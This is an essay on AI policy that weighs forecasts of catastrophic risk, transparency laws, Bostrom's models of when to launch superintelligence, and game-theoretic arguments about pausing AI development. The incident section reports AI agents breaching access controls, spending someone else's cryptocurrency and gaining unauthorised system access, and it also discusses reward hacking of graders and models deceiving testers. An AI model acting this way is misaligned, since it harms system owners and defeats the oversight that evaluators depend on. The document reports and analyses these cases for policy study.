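A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to believe their estimate of a very small risk. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second will overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only 1 percent of events, and by at most one percentage point. With a floor of f, the average gap between their scores is about f² under the logarithmic rule and f³ under the Brier rule, the two standard ways of scoring forecasts. Luck moves the average of N scores by about √(0.1/N), so N has to be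 around 1/f⁴ or 1/f⁶ for the gap to stand out. At f = 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule or a trillion under the Brier rule.

Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule, but that is still more than anyone makes.

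Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to guess high, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

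These criticisms are strong enough that nobody should treat a single figure as a measurement. But they matter much less for cheap policies than for expensive ones. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. At Posner's minimum value for human survival, $600 trillion, its expected benefit is $228 billion if the superforecasters' median is right and $1.8 trillion if the AI experts' is. A rule costing $100 billion is worthwhile on both figures, while a halt costing $1 trillion is worthwhile only on the second. (A superforecaster in the lowest quarter might reject both.)

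The essay's authors also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty should count against this prediction too, which seems right. If past cases and theory can't support an estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction, they can't support a confident claim that a pause would raise that chance either.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates and would still be worth having if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they asked governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself and to build resilience, so that society can absorb failures with unforeseen causes. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

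### When a high standard hides the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also start from how little is known about AI, but they see this as a reason to regulate. They were responding to politicians, investors and academics who wanted AI policy to wait for better evidence. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, said governments should keep existing rules until they understood how much more dangerous AI is than ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

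Casper and colleagues think a government that puts off transparency rules until it has proof of danger may never get that proof, because the rules would have helped to produce it. Meanwhile it has to rely on a skewed sample of the evidence, partly because companies decide what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched it but never published an account of the decisions that had led to the behaviour, so outside researchers couldn't learn from them.

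Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but much harder to detect subtler bias in the ideas it associates with that group. There is no data on an unprecedented harm until it happens. Price gives the example of the shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. Those successes made people less willing to listen to warnings.

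The researchers are another source of bias. Most are English-speaking men from a few countries, and Casper and colleagues worry that they will overlook problems elsewhere, such as discrimination by caste in India. Other researchers examined 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more appeals to technical performance than to ethical principles or users' rights. Technology companies also do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

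Industries have exploited demands for evidence before. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies paid for research that cast doubt on the harm they caused, then said the science was too unsettled to justify new laws. Casper and colleagues print three quotations without their sources and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The quotations are hard to tell apart, though one comes from 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter about AI by members of Congress. Casper and colleagues also point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* didn't disclose the industry positions of five of its seventeen authors. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations but gives no details.

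The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks because by 1965 doctors had large studies linking smoking to cancer. The companies were disputing existing evidence, whereas direct evidence about an AI catastrophe is thin. The historical examples also include only dangers that turned out to be real, and a list of false alarms would suggest the opposite lesson. Bias isn't limited to industry either, since much of the money for AI safety research comes from people who already fear a catastrophe. The point about access is much harder to answer, because outsiders can't study what companies keep to themselves.

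The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that poor evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these cost less and produce information.

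They propose fifteen such measures:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register frontier models and document their intended uses, computing power, security and shutdown procedures.
- Developers would assess the risks themselves, have independent experts do the same, publish plans for reducing the risks and monitor models after release.
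- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and regulators the full ones, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers would report serious incidents, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and AI-generated content would carry labels.

Documents matter so much because companies now have a reason not to write things down. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw could help the other side win a lawsuit. If every developer had to record its risks, a company would gain less by staying ignorant of them. Casper and colleagues found that, as of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only the one calling for a government institute.

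Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies had already promised to do the most demanding ones voluntarily. A smaller company might still find outside risk assessments expensive. The second objection is that the information might lead to stricter laws later. They answer convincingly that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

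Most of these measures would probably also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because better information about AI is useful even if extinction is very unlikely. The two sides therefore disagree less about reporting rules than about a pause or a ban, and none of the fifteen measures settles how much evidence would justify either.

### California's veto

California faced the question of how much evidence a restriction should need in September 2024, with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to turn off models under their control, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm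 or imminent threats to public safety.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, and several colleagues urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject SB 1047, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but refused to accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He was asking for evidence about where the technology was heading, which is a lower standard than proof of past harm.

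Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered only large, expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards to even their most basic functions. By Casper and colleagues' distinction, the bill's safety plans were process rules, and they would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. His veto blocked these as well as the liability provisions and shutdown requirement, which went further.

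Newsom then commissioned the missing analysis. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) named the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the experts he asked for help. Li was also one of the five authors whose industry ties Casper and colleagues criticised. Her group's report, published in June 2025, took a broader view of evidence than Lofgren's letter. It said nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage, and it recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

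Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Like SB 1047, it applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, so Newsom's objection to laws based on size can't have been decisive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said his company had argued for a stronger version. After rejecting a bill that combined process rules with heavier duties, California started with process rules, which is roughly the order Casper and colleagues recommend.

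### The evidence dilemma

Laws like SB 53 help only if information arrives in time to be useful. The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting too early and acting too late. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it arises because AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Countries that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report series, and 29 of them nominated advisers, as did the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. Experts wrote the report and had full control over its content.

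The report summarises what researchers know so that governments can make better-informed decisions, but it doesn't recommend a standard of evidence. The dilemma is harder for the most severe harms from AI, which remain uncertain, so a regulator may have to decide from indirect signs. Some other harms already have a record that regulators can study.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In 2026 those signs began to include real incidents. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI set up a public page for reports of misbehaving agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first reports under the new system in September. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations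 about misaligned agent activity by 26 September (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

One agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded health statistics. Another found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to make a payment. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, both agents questioned whether they were allowed to do this, then went ahead. These cases are more informative than the staged experiments of earlier years because the systems and the owners were real. They also make it harder to argue that misaligned behaviour appears only when researchers set out to provoke it.

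These incidents are still a long way from a catastrophe. The agents were pursuing ordinary tasks by forbidden means, and Forlini's account includes no attempt to take lasting power from people. Faulty grading during training is one plausible explanation. An automated grader didn't consistently penalise the agent that downloaded the health data, and Yoshua Bengio argued that when a grader misses successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. OpenAI has since tightened its security, improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. If this explanation is correct, developers can fix the graders they know are faulty. But a more capable agent trained with a faulty grader might learn to cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

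Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Anthropic had a similar problem. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which staff found while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. How reassuring that result is depends on how thorough the search was, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

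The Claude cases are weaker evidence about the models' motives than OpenAI's cases are. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic wrote to Congress that this error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back and that Amodei accepted it could have handled it better. A model that attacks a real computer because it believes the computer is simulated may have no bad intentions. But the computer's owner suffers the same intrusion, and the same mistake with a stronger model could do much more damage.

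Incident reports might eventually give forecasters some of the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor say they lack. Astronomers can predict large impacts from small ones because the same physics governs both. Small AI failures would be a good guide to large ones only if they had the same causes. But the worst scenarios involve systems that behave well until they are powerful enough not to, and such systems might leave no small incidents to count.

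### What the outside evaluators could establish

Companies also publish their own assessments of whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company admitted that capabilities might change suddenly as models grew and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. These ratings are also judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about unexplained probabilities apply to them as much as to predictions of doom.

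Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree about the risk as of July, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

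Both campaigners and their opponents can quote this review. It is evidence against shutting down the models that were in use in July, but it is much less reassuring about later models, because a safety case that depends on limited capability gets weaker as models improve. The review was also fairly light, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

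METR had more access for a second study, about the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after the date it assessed, which illustrates the evidence dilemma.

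The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it added that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic's reason is understandable, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worries METR, but it means a legislator has to take the conclusions on trust.

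### What would change their minds

In 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they believed this, they would support making the safe transition to such AI a global priority. They didn't believe it, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they consider a poor guide to what AI can do in the world. They would give more weight to measurements of how AI changes people's jobs, the labour market or military spending. METR's study of research at Anthropic is close to the sort of evidence they asked for. They accept that extinction forecasts could in theory become reliable too, but they don't expect it.

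Other sceptics have been less specific. Casado wants to know how much danger AI adds compared with existing computer systems, but hasn't said how much would be enough to justify a restriction. The seventeen researchers proposed milestones such as a list of the ways AI could cause harm and research on how much risk it adds. Casper and colleagues complain that these milestones are so vague that an opponent of regulation could keep asking for more, even though existing work arguably meets them already.

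Casper and colleagues don't give a threshold for restrictions either, and leave lawmakers to decide what the new information justifies. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. It doesn't specify which experiments would create that consensus, and good test results might not convince people who expect a dangerous system to pass its tests.

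AI companies have come closest to naming in advance the observations that are supposed to trigger further precautions, by setting capability thresholds. But Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between its two risk reports. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has also criticised the company for abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended dropping the commitment by saying the company needed flexibility.

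## What would delay cost, and could it make things worse?

People can believe that superintelligence is very dangerous and still oppose a pause. Some think a delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, because a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and even ageing. Others expect a pause to increase the danger, for example by giving a careless rival time to catch up. Many doubt that any government would stop while another kept going.

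### The people who die while waiting

The most detailed case for hurrying is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), by the philosopher whose 2014 book made superintelligence a serious academic worry. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays alive, whereas everyone now living will eventually die if superintelligence is never built, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

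The paper considers only people who are alive today, not those who might be born later, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. It looks mostly at how long and how well these people live.

In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises the life expectancy of people now alive when

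(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

The calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. If p is the probability that the launch causes extinction, launching gives a higher average when p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even with a 90 percent risk of extinction, the average is 140 years.

The 40 is a reasonable round number, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is roughly 0.07 percent a year. If everyone kept that rate forever, they would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether medicine could achieve this. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33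 percent.

The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people instead count each year as worth 3 percent less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 and 40 years about 18, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 44 percent.

### Choosing a date

Humanity could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r. People die at a rate m₀ (1/40 a year) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400 a year) after a successful one. If the launch happens in year t, they can expect to live for

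(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living long enough to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. The total is highest when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For example, suppose the risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 45 percent, while 2.5 percent of people die, so waiting is worthwhile. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less of it. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19 percent, and from then on the deaths outweigh the gain in safety.

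Faster research can make the best delay longer or shorter. If research removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, people would do best to launch immediately, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. If it removed half each year, they would do best to wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3 percent.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. Discounting usually postpones the launch because it makes the extra centuries less valuable. A better quality of life after the launch brings it forward. The third, diminishing value, makes people more cautious because ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. The table shows the best delay when research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

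| | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

(One figure elsewhere in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* looks like a misprint. For a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the basic model's table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

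The death rate is a more serious problem. The model assumes a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, which means about 200 million deaths annually. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive won't die for decades. With the real rate in the basic formula, the risk at which people should launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and a world starting at 20 percent would wait for years instead of eight months. Using the current rate overcorrects somewhat, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but the model clearly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

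The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually mean an earlier launch.

### Fast first, then slow

In his fuller models, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety research advances at a steady pace. He expects it to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He expects it to slow down again once the easy problems are solved.

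In one scenario, research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk a year for the five years it takes to build the system. The rate then rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, falls to 25 percent for the next year, and returns to 5 percent. These roughly 16 months cut the risk almost in half, which would take nearly 13 years at the earlier rate. A year of waiting leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it comes, so it makes sense to wait when a year reduces the risk most.

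If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20 percent. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, they would do best to skip the five years, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The conclusion depends on an assumed burst of progress, which nobody has measured. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the final months of research could be much less useful than Bostrom assumes. Developers who rush to be first may also have no time left for the pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, and that testing is of little use unless the people in charge let the results change their plans.

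### What the arithmetic leaves out

The most obvious omission is future generations. Suppose a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year. In the basic model, people alive today would do best to launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. If they gave up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve that risk to 16 percent.

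Binder's earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the chance that some other disaster would destroy civilisation first. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept more. A few percent is far below the risks at which launching is often the better choice in the 2026 models.

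Another objection uses the paper's own arithmetic. According to a footnote, p can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about the future should prefer it to a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

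Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both points are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that counting years of life can't settle whether a gamble is permissible. The more elaborate models have the same limit because they also count years of life.

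The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he argues that most people would never accept a large risk of death in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he points out that the paper he is criticizing never mentions consent. This is a strong objection to a company or government acting alone. People who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, but the survivors could still change their minds, whereas nobody could after extinction.

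Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does say explicitly that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also told critics that he wouldn't endorse a purely person-affecting view, and that he treats such a view as one part of a fuller ethics. But a slogan about moving swiftly is easier to remember than those caveats, so it's understandable that Häggström fears policymakers will take the paper literally.

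Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, dispute the argument for delay based on future generations. The usual argument is that extinction would destroy almost all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk outweighs any loss to people now alive. That would be true of extinction by asteroid, but after an AI takeover the machines might build a flourishing civilisation of their own, and a strict utilitarian counts the welfare of every conscious being equally. On this view, the usual argument implicitly relies on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species.

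The argument shows that extinction doesn't have to mean the loss of everything valuable, but not that the machines would be conscious or want anything worth having. Its supporters accept that a utilitarian could favour delay on those grounds. The argument also has little force against advocates who aren't utilitarians, since someone can oppose a takeover simply because it would kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

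### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. Military exemptions could move research out of public view. If a pause never came and no catastrophe followed, the people who had called for it might lose their credibility. He doesn't estimate how likely these harms are. Reducing some of these risks could increase others. A weakly enforced pause could move research to less careful countries, while strict global enforcement could become permanent or lead towards totalitarian control.

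He therefore finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to slow down by itself and use up its lead time working on safety. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up, which also makes it short.

How long the leader can safely pause depends partly on how the competitor makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leading country and a follower six months behind, which at first gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader can therefore safely pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests, but not for years. Some domestic safety rules raised global risk in the model because they slowed the leader late in development, when the follower could catch up and have very capable systems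 of its own.

If a pause stops training but companies keep installing chips, progress could also be much faster when the pause ends. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. After a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times as much computing power and would advance about four times as fast from the same starting point. This is a good argument against a pause that covers training alone. Limiting the supply of chips as well would largely avoid the problem, but it would be harder to enforce and would affect many ordinary uses of computers.

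Existing AI systems stay in use during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the danger they pose in that time with the safety that research adds for later systems. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds months of exposure to that danger. By Gan's illustrative figures, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 percent, which could easily justify the wait.

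Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures that work only for a while can make the eventual harm worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her will make her injuries worse.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

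- A serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

This argument implies that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present it as a puzzle and discuss several ways out. Safety research might improve faster than the danger grows, but they doubt it, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and preventing all disasters takes far more precision than causing one. Society might also learn from failures or limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both help prevent failures and limit the damage, just as handles on a cliff make climbing easier and let a falling climber catch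 herself.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that failure is certain. Suppose that without safeguards, a failure would be certain and would kill a million people, and that safeguards would triple the toll of any failure that still happened. Safeguards that left a 50 percent chance of failure would raise expected deaths to 1.5 million, but safeguards that left a 10 percent chance would lower them to 300,000. The argument therefore works only if safety measures mostly postpone disasters and rarely prevent them. Even then, it is a much stronger argument against patching dangerous systems than against stopping their development, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a ban on some kinds of research might follow from it.

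### Would a rival stop too?

Governments often say they can't pause because a rival would win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to see when a country would gain by stopping. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

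The game has two countries, and each either races or pauses. Racing gives a speed advantage but carries a 15 percent chance that the winner's superintelligence escapes control, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. If one country wins safely, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is how much more the winner gets than the loser. If either country's superintelligence escapes control, both countries lose C.

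Suppose the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. With fairly little uncertainty about the technology, a country that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
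| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain from a joint pause. Above about 1.6, a country prefers to pause if it trusts its rival to pause too. Above about 8.9, it prefers to pause even if the rival races, because joining the race would make a catastrophe more likely. These thresholds fall if the loser still shares some of the benefits or if countries are less sure who would win.

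The result changes if one country is more capable than the other. Suppose one has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. That country would pause whatever its rival did once C passed about 1.4, but the rival would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it, which is the outcome that opponents of a unilateral pause fear most.

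If losing control means extinction, C should be far above 8.9 for any government that values its citizens' lives, so the model seems to favour a moratorium strongly. But that depends on the 15 percent. If racing carried a 1 percent risk and gave the same speed advantage, the thresholds would rise to about 38 and 171. (In the paper's formulas a smaller risk also shrinks the speed advantage, which hides this effect.)

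The game also treats pausing unusually favorably. A pause removes the danger completely, and one of the countries still ends up with superintelligence. The model therefore assumes that safety research succeeds, and it doesn't count any loss from the years of waiting that concern Bostrom.

Roussel and colleagues list other limits: the countries choose only once, only two of them matter, and domestic politics plays no part. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing public statements, polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They don't mention that Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Their claim that a pause can be in a country's interest is much better supported than their suggestion that governments are starting to see it that way.

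Even countries willing to pause would need to detect cheating. In Gan's model, both sides of an agreement keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret project could reach the frontier. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but 5.7 months after two years. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Joint safety research extends that limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, but all three limits are well short of the five-year pause, ending in 2040, in the AI Futures Project's plan.

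### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, especially how much future generations count. But people with the same values can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about facts. Yudkowsky and Soares regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. If they are right, the risk is above 97 percent, and even by Bostrom's simplest calculation it is better not to launch.

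For people who think the risk is lower, the most important question is how much safer a delay would make superintelligence. A pause that produces no useful research loses lives and gains nothing, so anyone who expects that outcome should choose between going ahead and a permanent ban. The best time to pause depends on when the research works best. People have reason to pause late if they think testing a finished system will reveal its flaws, but to stop before anyone builds it if they expect it to deceive its testers.

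How much people would lose by waiting depends on whether long life requires superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if ordinary medicine or weaker AI were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the factors he does model.

Finally, people disagree about how close the rivals are and whether inspectors could find a secret project. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, or 4.4 months if the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

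## Which policies do advocates ask for?

Advocates ask for many policies, from a rule that makes companies report accidents to a treaty that would stop AI training worldwide. Disputes about rivals and the downsides of delay matter a great deal for the treaty but hardly at all for the reporting rule. The table orders the policies roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Request | What it restricts | What triggers it | Who has to prove what | Can governments undo it? | Backers include |
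|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Secrecy about safety plans and accidents | A developer's size, or an accident | Developers publish their plans but don't have to prove safety | Easily, by repeal | Encode, Public First Action, Anthropic |
| Outside testing | Release of untested models | A new advanced model | Developers hand over the model and testers look for danger | Easily, by repeal | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal |
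| Liability | Nothing in advance, but companies pay for harm | Harm | Usually the injured person, who has to show that the product was defective | By repeal, though courts may still hear old claims | Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley |
| Licensing and shutdown capability | Building or selling powerful models without permission or an off switch | Usually the computing power used in training | The developer has to show that it meets the rules | Slowly, once an agency exists and companies have adapted to it | Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which sponsored SB 1047 |
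| Commitments triggered by a measured danger | Going further without stronger safeguards | A test that reveals a dangerous capability | The developer, once the test result comes in | Very easily if voluntary | METR and several frontier companies |
| Conditional pause | Training more capable models | A law or agreement, usually at once | Whoever wants to resume has to meet the condition | It ends when someone meets the condition | PauseAI, and the Future of Life Institute in 2023 |
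| Ban on superintelligence | Building a class of systems | A definition, sometimes with a list of warning signs | Whoever wants to lift the ban | Only by a new law or after stated conditions | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Senator Bernie Sanders |
| International treaty | Large training runs everywhere, and perhaps chips and research | Limits on computing power | Anyone who wants to exceed the limits | With difficulty, since countries have to renegotiate or leave | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI |

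### Requests that leave development running

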